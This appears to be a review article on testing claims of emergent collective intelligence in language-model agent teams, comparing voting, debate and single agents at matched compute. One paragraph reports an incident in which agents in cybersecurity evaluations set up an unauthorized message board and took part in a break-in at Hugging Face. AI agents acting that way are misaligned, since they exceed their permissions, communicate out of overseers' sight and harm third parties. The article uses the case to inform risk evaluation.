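# Testing claims of emergent collective intelligence in language model agent teams

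## What agent teams are and what is claimed for them

An agent team is a set of AI agents (programs built on language models) that exchange messages or pass on work to produce one result. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have built such teams to write software, plan experiments and answer exam questions, and many have reported that the team did better than a single model. They often describe the gain as collective intelligence, synergy or emergence. Riedl and Rosas (2026) object in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that these labels usually rest on no formal criterion, so nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them.

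A team may also score higher simply because it usually uses far more computation than a single answer does, or because it contains one strong model that would have done just as well alone. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments, and the right experiment depends on what the team consists of and exactly what is claimed for it.

### From a language model to a team

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and it produces an answer by choosing one token after another. The choice usually has a random element, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers. Each complete answer is called a sample. A call is one request to the model and the text it returns. Providers mostly charge by the token, so token counts are a convenient measure of a system's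 spending.

An agent is a language model run in a loop with instructions and often tools, such as web search, so that it can take several steps on a task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) define the loop as one in which the model picks an action based on the history of its earlier actions and their results, receives an observation from its environment, and repeats with both added to the history. The paper counts a system as a single agent as long as everything happens inside one such loop, even if the model criticizes and rewrites its own drafts.

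Many teams get their variety from persona prompts, which give an agent an identity or profession, such as "you are an immunologist". These can be elaborate, like those in Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), which included a name, age, occupation, personality traits and personal values. But a persona doesn't change the underlying model. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) note that most work on agent teams uses copies of one model, and that adding personas is no substitute for the differences in knowledge that come from different training.

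In this example, which uses invented figures, a town's transport office asks a small team of agents whether an electric bus costs less than a diesel one over twelve years.

1. A planner splits the question in two: what do the buses cost to buy, and what do they cost to run?
2. One worker looks up prices and returns 500,000 for the electric bus and 300,000 for the diesel.
3. The other worker returns running costs of 25,000 a year for the electric bus and 45,000 for the diesel.
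4. A critic receives both notes and objects that the electric bus will need a new battery in its eighth year, at about 100,000. The second worker checks this and corrects its figure.
5. An aggregator adds everything up and writes the reply: 900,000 for the electric bus, 840,000 for the diesel, so the diesel is cheaper.

Without the critic, the electric total would have been 800,000 and the team would have reached the opposite answer, so the exchange mattered. But all five agents may be the same model under different prompts, and the team needed at least six calls where a single agent needs one. A single agent told to list the costs, check for omissions and then calculate the total might have found the battery too. Someone would have to run the comparison to find out, because the transcript doesn't show what a single agent would have done.

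### Common designs

The simplest way to combine several answers is a majority vote. The system draws independent samples, without any messages between agents, and takes the most common answer. When the samples come from one model, researchers also call this self-consistency. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each of three samples has a 60% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The majority is then right 64.8% of the time, and at least one sample is right 93.6% of the time. The second figure is the pool's coverage, which is the share of problems for which the pool contains at least one correct answer. Samples from one model tend to share mistakes, so both figures are usually lower in practice. A vote without messages is barely a team, but Kim and colleagues count designs that only combine isolated outputs as a team architecture, which they call "independent".

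In debate, the agents first answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds, and usually finish with a vote. Researchers disagree about how much the revising adds beyond voting alone.

In a Mixture of Agents, several models answer and another model combines their answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged the models in layers and gave each model all the outputs of the previous layer. They told the combining model that some of the responses might be biased or wrong and asked it for one refined reply. With six openly available models in three layers, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares answers with those of a reference model. GPT-4 Omni, then the strongest single model on that test, scored 57.5%.

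The same paper includes a more informative comparison, which uses a two-layer version. The score was 47.8% when the final model worked from one proposed answer, 56.7% when it worked from six answers sampled from one model, and 61.3% when the six answers came from six different models. About two thirds of the improvement came with extra samples from a single model.

Role pipelines give each agent a fixed job. MetaGPT, a system for writing software, has an architect, a coder and a tester; Virtual Lab, a system for scientific research, has a lead investigator who runs meetings with specialist agents. Such teams also differ in who may write to whom. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) distinguishes between a chain, in which work moves along a fixed sequence, a star, in which a central controller directs specialists, and a mesh, in which agents interact more freely. In the systems that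 *InconLens* (2026) covers, the central controller splits up the request, assigns the parts, monitors progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop.

Self-organizing groups start without fixed jobs. Pappu, El and colleagues had four models hold an open discussion for four rounds, with the speaking order randomized, and then took a majority vote. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-organizing" for a more engineered process. One team member reviews transcripts of earlier collaborations and proposes better ways to organize the conversation, and the researchers freeze the most useful of these strategies before testing the team on new problems.

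### Five claims under one name

Riedl quotes a 2023 paper in which Chen and colleagues promised "greater-than-the-sum-of-its-parts" effects, and Wang and colleagues wrote about harnessing the "collective expertise" of several models. Phrases like these can cover at least five different claims, and a team can easily satisfy some and fail the rest. For example, an invented team of three different models answers 68 of 100 exam questions correctly. Working alone, with one call per question, the models get 62, 55 and 48 right.

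| The team's 68 against | Correct out of 100 | Does the team win? |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the middling model | 55 | Yes |
| The best member, working alone | 62 | Yes |
| The best member as a single agent with the team's budget | 71 | No |
| A routing oracle over the members' separate answers | 79 | No |
| Whether the team's behaviour carries information absent from its parts | No score | The scores can't tell |

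Beating a single call to one model is the easiest of these, because a team can do it just by including a better model than the one it is compared with.

A team shows what organizational psychologists call strong synergy when it outscores its best member, the one that scores highest when working alone. (Pappu, El and colleagues also count a tie.) It shows weak synergy when it outscores only the members' average, which is 55 here. The invented team outscores both its best member and the average. However, its best member answered each question once, while the team drafted answers, raised objections and made revisions.

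Compute matching removes that advantage by giving both sides the same budget, measured in tokens, money, arithmetic operations or time. The single agent can spend its budget on sampling more answers and taking a vote, or on longer reasoning. In the control that Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues call linearization, one model plays every role of the team in turn at about the team's budget. With matched compute, the invented team scores 68, while its best member, working alone for longer, scores 71.

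In practice, teams do better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, holding prompts, tools and budgets equal. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's, on financial analysis that divides well into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning tasks where each step depends on the last.

A routing oracle is a hypothetical selector that picks a correct answer whenever at least one member gave one independently, so its score equals the coverage of the members' separate answers. In the example, the models working alone answered 79 questions correctly between them, and the best member missed 17 of those. The team's six extra correct answers could all have come from choosing correct answers that other members had already given to those 17 questions. If the team had scored above 79, choosing alone could not have explained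 the score, because some correct answers would have had to arise during the team's work.

Two complications come with the oracle. A team can stay below it and still produce new correct answers, because it may lose others along the way. One of the teams that Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues tested, on science and logic questions, had a correct answer somewhere in its pool of candidates on 87.9% of problems. The oracle's figure was 79.6%, yet the team's final answers were right only 72.8% of the time, since it often picked the wrong candidate. (A pool from up to ten strategies also has more chances to contain a correct answer than three separate attempts do.)

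A team can also beat the oracle and still gain nothing over a single agent. On problems from HMMT, a student mathematics competition, another of their teams scored 39.4% against the oracle's 36.4%. OpenAI's o3-mini, playing all the roles by itself with about the same amount of compute, also scored 39.4%. The oracle chooses among a few answers that took little compute to produce, so a persuasive case for teamwork has to show that the team beats both the oracle and a single agent with matched compute.

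The remaining claim is that the team's behaviour carries synergistic information, which is information about an outcome that is available only from several parts taken together. For example, if two agents each write 0 or 1 and the outcome depends on whether the digits match, one digit alone may not help predict the outcome, but both together determine it. Riedl and Rosas want researchers to speak of emergence only where such information exists. This condition is demanding, but a team can meet it without performing well. Riedl wrote that an experiment built around the condition did not attempt to show a team outperforming a solo agent.

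Which of these claims is true determines what people who assess the risks of AI systems have to test. If a team achieves only what its best member could achieve on the same budget, evaluators can test a single agent with that budget. If a team reaches results that no member reaches alone, even with a large budget, then tests of one model at a time will miss dangerous abilities. The question became more practical in July 2026, when agents in cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI turned a shared software repository into an unauthorized message board. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues recount that about 1,200 agents took part, some assigned tasks to others, and hundreds became involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that the agents organized themselves, but not how much this added to what one agent with a large budget could have done.

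### The same problem in human groups

Psychologists use the phrase "collective intelligence" more narrowly. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, defined it as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks, by analogy with general intelligence in individuals. In two studies, they put 699 people into groups of two to five and set them visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in one study and 44% in the other. A different method of extracting the factor gave 31% and 35%. The factor c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher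 on c when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they shared the talking more evenly.

In the main criticism, *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. Participants who made little effort, and statistical dependence within the data, might have inflated even that amount. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) cite work by Bates and Gupta in which members' own IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. The study by Rowe and colleagues, with only 29 groups, favoured two factors over one.

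Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, now support a hierarchical model with components for memory, attention and reasoning, based on 22 studies and 1,356 groups. An earlier meta-analysis had the same counts, and Rowe and colleagues had criticized it for leaving out other researchers' tests, most of which reached different conclusions. To an outsider, there therefore still seems to be little independent support for c.

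The dispute has limited relevance to agent teams because nearly everything claimed for them concerns synergy rather than the c factor. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of the human research, treats the two as separate lines of work. The c factor ranks groups against other groups, so a group could rank high and still do worse than its best member.

On synergy the useful precedents are older. In the 1930s Marjorie Shaw gave puzzles to students, some alone and some in groups of four. Three of 21 individuals solved a river-crossing puzzle about jealous husbands, against three of five groups, and Shaw credited the interaction within the groups. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, asked what would happen if interaction did nothing and a group succeeded whenever at least one member could have solved the puzzle alone. If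 one person succeeds with probability p, a group of k people then succeeds with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 3/21 and k = 4, the formula gives 0.46. The observed rate was 0.60, but with only five groups a gap that large would occur by chance 38% of the time. The formula's prediction was also close for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs (0.33 predicted, 0.40 observed). It failed for missionaries and cannibals, another river-crossing puzzle, which three of the five groups solved but no individual did.

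Later psychologists called this standard "truth-wins", and the routing oracle derives directly from it. Lorge and Solomon also saw how a group might exceed it. If a puzzle has two stages, a group can succeed when one member can solve the first stage and another the second, even if neither could solve the whole puzzle. With guessed but plausible proportions of each type of solver, this model gave 0.61 for the jealous husbands puzzle. They chose these proportions to fit the result, so the model is more an illustration than a test. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues describe a very similar case in one of their HMMT problems. All three models first answered wrongly; o3-mini had the right central idea but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, Claude Sonnet 4 checked the correction, and the team reached the correct answer.

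Taylor, Berry and Block applied the same kind of control to brainstorming in 1958. Alex Osborn, who popularized the method, had claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. According to Diehl and Stroebe's *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (1987), participants brainstormed for twelve minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The experimenters then formed "nominal groups" by pooling the ideas of four people who had worked alone and counting duplicates once. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones.

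In 1987 Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them and did equally well in the other four, all of which used pairs. Findings on average quality and the number of good ideas were mixed. In their own experiments, Diehl and Stroebe traced most of the loss to group members having to take turns speaking. Agents can write in parallel, so this cause may not apply to them. Nominal groups are still a very good control for agent teams, because independent samples, pooled or put to a vote, form a nominal group and use less compute than a conversation.

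## Experiments that compare discussion with voting

A majority vote on the agents' first answers in a debate takes almost no extra computation. If the vote does as well as the full debate, then reading one another's answers and revising their own did not improve the agents' result.

### Why voting helps

Suppose five voters face a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

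10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

The vote is right about 68% of the time, eight percentage points more often than a single voter, even though the voters learn nothing from each other. With 25 such voters, the vote is right about 85% of the time.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer, a vote becomes almost certain to find it as the number of independent agents grows. When a question has many possible answers, this can hold even if each agent is wrong more often than right. However, the paper's formulas for the vote's minimum chance of success are very loose for small teams. For five voters who are each right 60% of the time, they guarantee only a 9.5% chance that the vote is right.

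The assumption that votes are independent is weak, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, so a vote of five is right on 99.1% of the easy half but only 16.3% of the hard half. Its overall accuracy is 57.7%, slightly below the 60% the model averages alone.

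Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of independent answers. If N answers are equally reliable and every pair has correlation ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, five answers are worth about 2.3, and even an unlimited supply is worth only 3.3. The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so its figures don't carry over exactly to votes, but votes have a similar ceiling.

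### Why debate among copies may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also asked what happens, in theory, when identical agents read one another's answers and revise. Their model works like a set of urns:

1. Each of five agents has an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly.
2. Each agent draws a ball, announces the answer on it and puts it back.
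3. Every agent adds five balls to its own urn, one for each announced answer (including its own).
4. On average, three of the five announced answers are right. The urn then holds, on average, six right balls out of ten, which is 60% again.

More generally, if an urn holds S balls, a share p of them right, and N agents announce answers, the expected share afterwards is

(pS + pN) / (S + N) = p.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. The share can still change in an individual debate. It rises to 80% if all five agents happen to be right and falls to 40% if only one is. Over many debates these changes cancel out.

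The theorem is about one agent's chance of being right, and the accuracy of the final vote can behave differently. In the example above, one exchange lowers the vote's accuracy from 68.3% to 66.7%, because the agents have added the same balls and now share more of their errors. If each agent started with a 40% chance of being right, the same exchange would raise the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) overstates the result by describing it as a proof that debate cannot beat a majority vote in expectation.

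The theorem requires the other agents' average chance of being right to equal the agent's own. This condition holds for identical agents that all read one another's answers. It can fail when agents are connected in a line or a ring, because neighbours then read different answers. It generally fails for individual agents in a team of different models.

Step 3 makes a more doubtful assumption, that an agent counts answers and ignores the arguments for them. Right and wrong answers then influence the agent equally, so it is unsurprising that reading them doesn't help. A correct derivation might influence a real model more than a faulty one, and the model's accuracy would then drift upwards. A real model might also give the majority more than its proportional weight. In either case, the martingale property would no longer hold.

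To check the theory, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five debating agents over five rounds and called the curves essentially flat. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, this was true on four of the seven benchmarks, but accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points on the other three. The first recorded round also seems to come after the agents' first exchange. If so, accuracy on arithmetic had already fallen much further by that round, from 81.4% for a single agent to 54.0% for the average debater. The martingale describes the later rounds on some tasks quite well, but it doesn't explain a fall that large.

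### Early comparisons and a test on seven benchmarks

Du and colleagues introduced the standard form of debate in 2023 and tested it on 100 school mathematics problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the experiment with the same prompts and three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems of the benchmark, GSM8K.

A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. One round of debate, which takes six responses, scored 83.2%, and a second round, which brings the total to nine, scored 83.0%. Votes over six and nine samples scored higher, at 85.3% and 88.2%. Du and colleagues had compared debate with a vote over three samples, which scored 82.5% here, so debate looked slightly better. Even matching the number of responses favors debate, because it leaves out the extra text that debaters have to read.

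Choi and colleagues ran a broader test with teams of five copies of a small open model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a single agent, for a vote among five agents' initial answers, and for a two-round debate in which each agent reads all the others' answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: one agent | Vote | Debate | Llama 3.1 8B: one agent | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
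| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 49.0 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF (picking the better reply) | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
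| Average | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

The vote leads by about three points on average with either model. With Qwen, this lead comes entirely from the two mathematical benchmarks, and debate is ahead by an average of 1.3 points on the other five. With Llama, the vote also leads on those five, by 1.4 points. Each benchmark had between 100 and 300 questions, so a gap of two or three points on any one of them could easily be due to chance. Longer debates scored lower, with Qwen's average falling from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Three GPT-4 agents debating for one round scored within about a point of the vote on all four benchmarks tried.

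The way the scoring program found the final answer in a model's reply affected scores more than debate did. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, Qwen scored 94.0% on GSM8K with voting and 88.7% with debate. With the answer-finding rules from Du and colleagues, it scored 67.0% with voting and 75.3% with debate. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from replies that were easier for the program to read.

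They also tried to improve the debate. In one version, each agent kept its answer once it was correct, which requires knowing the correct answers. Qwen averaged about 83% after five rounds, compared with 71% for the ordinary debate, partly because agents that were wrong got another try in every round. In other versions, which need no answer key, they told agents to keep an answer that matched the previous majority, or sometimes to adopt that majority's answer. The best of these averaged 76.3%, just below the plain vote.

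### How discussion loses correct answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, looked at what goes wrong inside a debate. They formed teams of ten copies of one model, which gave independent first answers, revised them in two further rounds and then voted. The experiment had three versions, which differed in what the agents read before revising:

- In the debate, an agent saw its own answer together with the answers, stated confidence and shortened rationales of the nine others.
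- In isolated self-correction, it saw only its own answer.
- In the unrelated-text control, it saw rationales that other agents had written for different problems. This tests whether the content of the rationales matters, or whether any extra text would have the same effect.

The problems came from GSM-Hard, which puts large, awkward numbers into school mathematics problems, and from five difficult subjects in the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The table shows the percentage of team answers that were correct.

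| Problems | Model | Debate | Isolated self-correction | Unrelated rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

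Debate did worse than isolated self-correction in all six rows and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly as input. The two Llama gaps could be due to chance. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better with rationales about other problems than with rationales about the problem it was solving. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated rationales may have contained useful arithmetic patterns. The first row uses 1,017 problems, and the others use 100 each, run three times. The paper's significance tests seem to treat repeated runs as new problems, so I trust the direction of the smaller gaps more than the reported p-values.

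They attribute the losses to three mechanisms.

*Conformity* means that agents drop their own answer for the most common one. On MMLU-Hard, 85.5% of Qwen's answers matched the previous round's most common answer. That figure overstates the problem because it seems to include agents who would have agreed anyway. Qwen agents who never saw one another's answers already agreed 81.7% of the time. Debate raised agreement to 90.1%, while accuracy ended six points lower. This increase in agreement is better evidence of conformity than the 85.5% figure. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-32B, agreement reached 96.5%, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds.

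*Contextual fragility* means that the extra text disrupts correct reasoning without producing agreement. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others, and agreement fell. On MMLU-Hard, they did so only 14.8% of the time. An earlier MMLU-Hard run had seemed just as bad, but a 350-token limit had cut off most of Ministral's replies before the final answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, debate's deficit shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3. Cut-off answers don't explain the collapse on GSM-Hard, where fewer than 1% of replies were unreadable.

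*Consensus collapse* means that the final vote rejects a correct answer that some agent still holds. When teams of Ministral agents debated GSM-Hard problems, at least one agent had the correct answer on 53.0% of them, but the team chose it on only 20.7%. Such a gap alone isn't evidence against debate. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger after isolated self-correction than after debate for all three models, because agents working alone keep more varied answers, including correct ones that lose the vote.

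The clearest evidence that teams lose correct answers through discussion comes from following the same problems through the rounds. In 100 cases on GSM-Hard, a team of Ministral agents succeeded with isolated self-correction but failed with debate. Before the debate, at least one agent had the right answer in 96 of these cases, and a majority had it in 56. So the teams lost correct answers held by a majority as well as those held by a minority.

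In these experiments, the agents did better when they didn't read one another's work. The results don't show that one agent beats a team, because the self-correcting agents also formed a team of ten and voted at the end.

### When discussion rescues an answer

Discussion also turns wrong answers into right ones. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) counted changes in both directions. They limited each method to 960 generated tokens per question. A single agent could use them all on one answer, three voters had 320 each, and a debate between two agents and a moderator divided them among seven calls. The questions came from GSM8K and from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages.

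| Questions | Model | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue | Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K | Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate beat voting only in the first row, where it used far more of its allowance. The median debate generated 518 tokens, while the three voters together generated 26. Ministral's poor voting result on GSM8K probably comes from sampling with too much randomness for arithmetic, as Hu and colleagues point out.

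For Llama on 300 MuSiQue questions, debate helped most when the three voters all gave different answers. In those cases, it corrected 16 wrong results and spoiled 2 right ones. When two voters agreed, it corrected 14 and spoiled 17, and when all three agreed, it corrected 17 and spoiled 18. Ministral showed the same pattern more weakly, with 14 corrected and 9 spoiled when all three differed.

Hu and colleagues conclude that debate is safe on questions where the voters disagree. A simpler explanation for this apparent safety is that debate had few correct answers to overturn, since Llama's vote was right on only about 12 of the 74 questions where all three voters differed. Ministral's was right on about 18 of 93, and debate overturned half of those. Holding a debate only when all the voters differ still seems a sensible policy. It beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7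 with Ministral, though both gains could be due to chance. However, the policy would miss debate's corrections on 17 of the 61 questions where Llama's voters agreed on a wrong answer.

### Evidence in favour of discussion

The strongest evidence for discussion at equal compute comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL conference's student workshop. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than most of those above, on 1,000 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. They estimated each method's computing time from its arithmetic operations and the data moved in memory, and tried many settings, up to about 20 times the compute of one answer.

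A single answer scored 64.3%. The best voting setup scored 68.7%, the best debate (four agents, two rounds) 70.0%, and the best Mixture of Agents 71.4%. The Mixture of Agents used copies of a single model, so its 2.7-point lead over voting can't come from combining different models' knowledge.

Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so debate's lead of 1.3 points could easily be chance, and the 2.7-point difference is not conclusive. All the methods answered the same questions, so a paired comparison would be more precise. Each score is also for the method's best setting, chosen using those same questions. This favours debate and Mixture of Agents, which have two quantities to adjust, while voting has one. Wunderlich and colleagues do report similar trends on a second benchmark and with an 8B model, which makes it less likely that the differences are due to chance alone.

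Other researchers accept that ordinary debate is unreliable and try to improve it. Nguyen and colleagues add a filter, which is another call to a language model. It passes on only the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority, so that a mistake repeated by several agents doesn't outweigh one correct answer. The debaters also see a confidence score for each answer and the result of the last vote. Over six benchmarks, this version's average accuracy was 1.1 to 5.9 points higher than that of a plain vote, depending on the model. This comparison doesn't account for the additional model calls.

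Zhu and colleagues change both the start of the debate and the way agents weigh answers. They draw a larger pool of answers and start the debate from a varied subset, which makes it more likely that at least one agent begins with the right answer. This can hurt when the model is usually right. If six of ten samples are right and the other four contain four different mistakes, the most varied group of five has one right answer and four wrong ones. A vote over all ten would have chosen the right answer. Their proof that variety helps assumes that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers grows, and this example shows how that assumption could fail.

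They also train the agents to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that reflects how often they are right, and to take the others' confidence into account. This can break the martingale. If right answers added two balls to each urn in the earlier example and wrong answers added one, an agent's expected accuracy would rise from 60% to about 68% after one exchange. The training seems necessary because untrained confidence is nearly useless. In the GSM-Hard experiments of Bertalanič and Fortuna, between 78% and 96% of first answers came with a stated confidence of 100. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and majority voting across six benchmarks. Since training changes the agents, the fair control is a vote among the trained agents, with as many samples as the debate's larger pool.

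### What could reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement may result from details of the set-up. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on six of the benchmarks that Choi and colleagues had used and followed their evaluation procedure. Ordinary debate scored 0.4 points higher than voting, whereas voting had scored 3.4 points higher on the same benchmarks in the earlier study. Differences of one or two points between methods therefore deserve little weight until someone else reproduces them.

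The budget probably matters too. A vote improves with more samples until it settles on the answer the model gives most often, after which more samples don't help. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the vote was still improving at nine samples, so those responses were better used for voting than for debate. In the experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues, the vote levelled off at about ten samples, while Mixture of Agents continued to improve. They recommend voting for budgets of up to three times what one answer requires. A model that reads the candidate answers can still reject the most common one, which a vote can't do with any number of samples.

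Voting may do so well in arithmetic because wrong calculations tend to produce many different numbers, so the right number can win with a modest share of the votes. In a multiple-choice exam, wrong answers are split among only a few options, and a tempting one can get more votes than the right answer. This leaves more voting errors for discussion to correct. The results for Qwen fit this explanation, but those for Llama fit it less well.

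Question difficulty and answer variety are hard to separate, because agents disagree more on hard questions. Zhu and colleagues found that debate gained more where first answers were more varied, and that this variety arose naturally on harder benchmarks. Wunderlich and colleagues also found larger gains on harder questions, with 9.0 points on the hardest group and 2.2 on the easiest. These figures average over all their methods, including voting, so they support spending more compute on hard questions but provide little evidence about discussion in particular.

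Model size alone doesn't explain much. The favourable result for debate came from a 70B model and most of the unfavourable ones from models a tenth that size, but the larger Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4 also gained little or nothing from it. Training a model to reason at length before it answers could matter more. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested one such model, Qwen3-8B, in teams of ten. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90%, against 86% for a vote on the first answers and 87% for isolated self-correction. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72%, one point below the vote. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so debate's gain over the vote on MMLU-Hard was four questions.

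## Experiments that give one agent the team's budget

To find out whether a task needs several agents, researchers have to give a single agent the team's budget. Many reports of successful teams lack this control, and comparisons between discussion and voting don't replace it.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering article from June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts several subagents to work on parts of it in parallel, and combines their findings. With the company's Claude Opus 4 model as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research test. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

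The gain came with much higher token use. In Anthropic's data, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses almost four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem.

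The article doesn't report a test of a single agent with the team's budget, and it gives the gain only in relative terms. A rise from 10% to 19% and one from 40% to 76% would both be gains of about 90%. But the link between tokens and success doesn't show that a single agent could have used the extra tokens equally well. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and in Anthropic's system the limit was 200,000 tokens. Each subagent has its own window, so the team can read far more in total. For very broad searches, a team may be the practical way to use a large token budget. Running subagents and tool calls in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

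### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team on the same budget:

1. Let Y be the correct answer and C everything in the single agent's context, including the question and its reasoning so far.
2. In a team, one agent writes a message M based on C, and the next agent works from M.
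3. By the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, M can't contain more information about Y than C does: I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).
4. The best possible guess from C is therefore wrong no more often than the best possible guess from M. An agent that has C could always write the same message itself and then make the guess that the next agent would have made.

Suppose the answer is one of four equally likely cities, and the context rules out all but one. If an agent passes on only the country, and two of the four cities are there, the next agent can be right at most half the time, while an agent with the full context can always be right.

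The theorem compares ideal readers, which make perfect use of whatever they are given. Real models overlook information, especially in long or confusing contexts. Tran and Kiela allow for this by replacing C with a degraded version. The theorem doesn't establish whether the degraded context or the message M is more informative, so a team could do better than a single agent.

M must also come from C alone. If the other agent is a different model with knowledge that the first one lacks, or if it searches the web or runs a program, its message can contain information that was never in C. The argument therefore doesn't cover Anthropic's system, in which subagents return with newly found pages. (A single agent could make the same searches, but then the comparison is about who searches better on a given budget, and the theorem has no bearing on that.)

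A more basic problem is that the budget doesn't appear in the proof. The theorem is about information, but many hard questions already contain all the information that determines their answers. Two large numbers determine their product, for example, but a model may need many steps to work it out. In Tran and Kiela's own experiment, a single agent's average accuracy rose from 29.0% with 100 tokens for thinking to 41.8% with 1,000, yet the proof's reasoning would imply that writing out thoughts can't help, because the agent derives them from a context it already has. The argument explains how a team can lose information when agents hand over work, but it can't show whether dividing up the work makes better or worse use of limited computation.

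### One agent against five team designs

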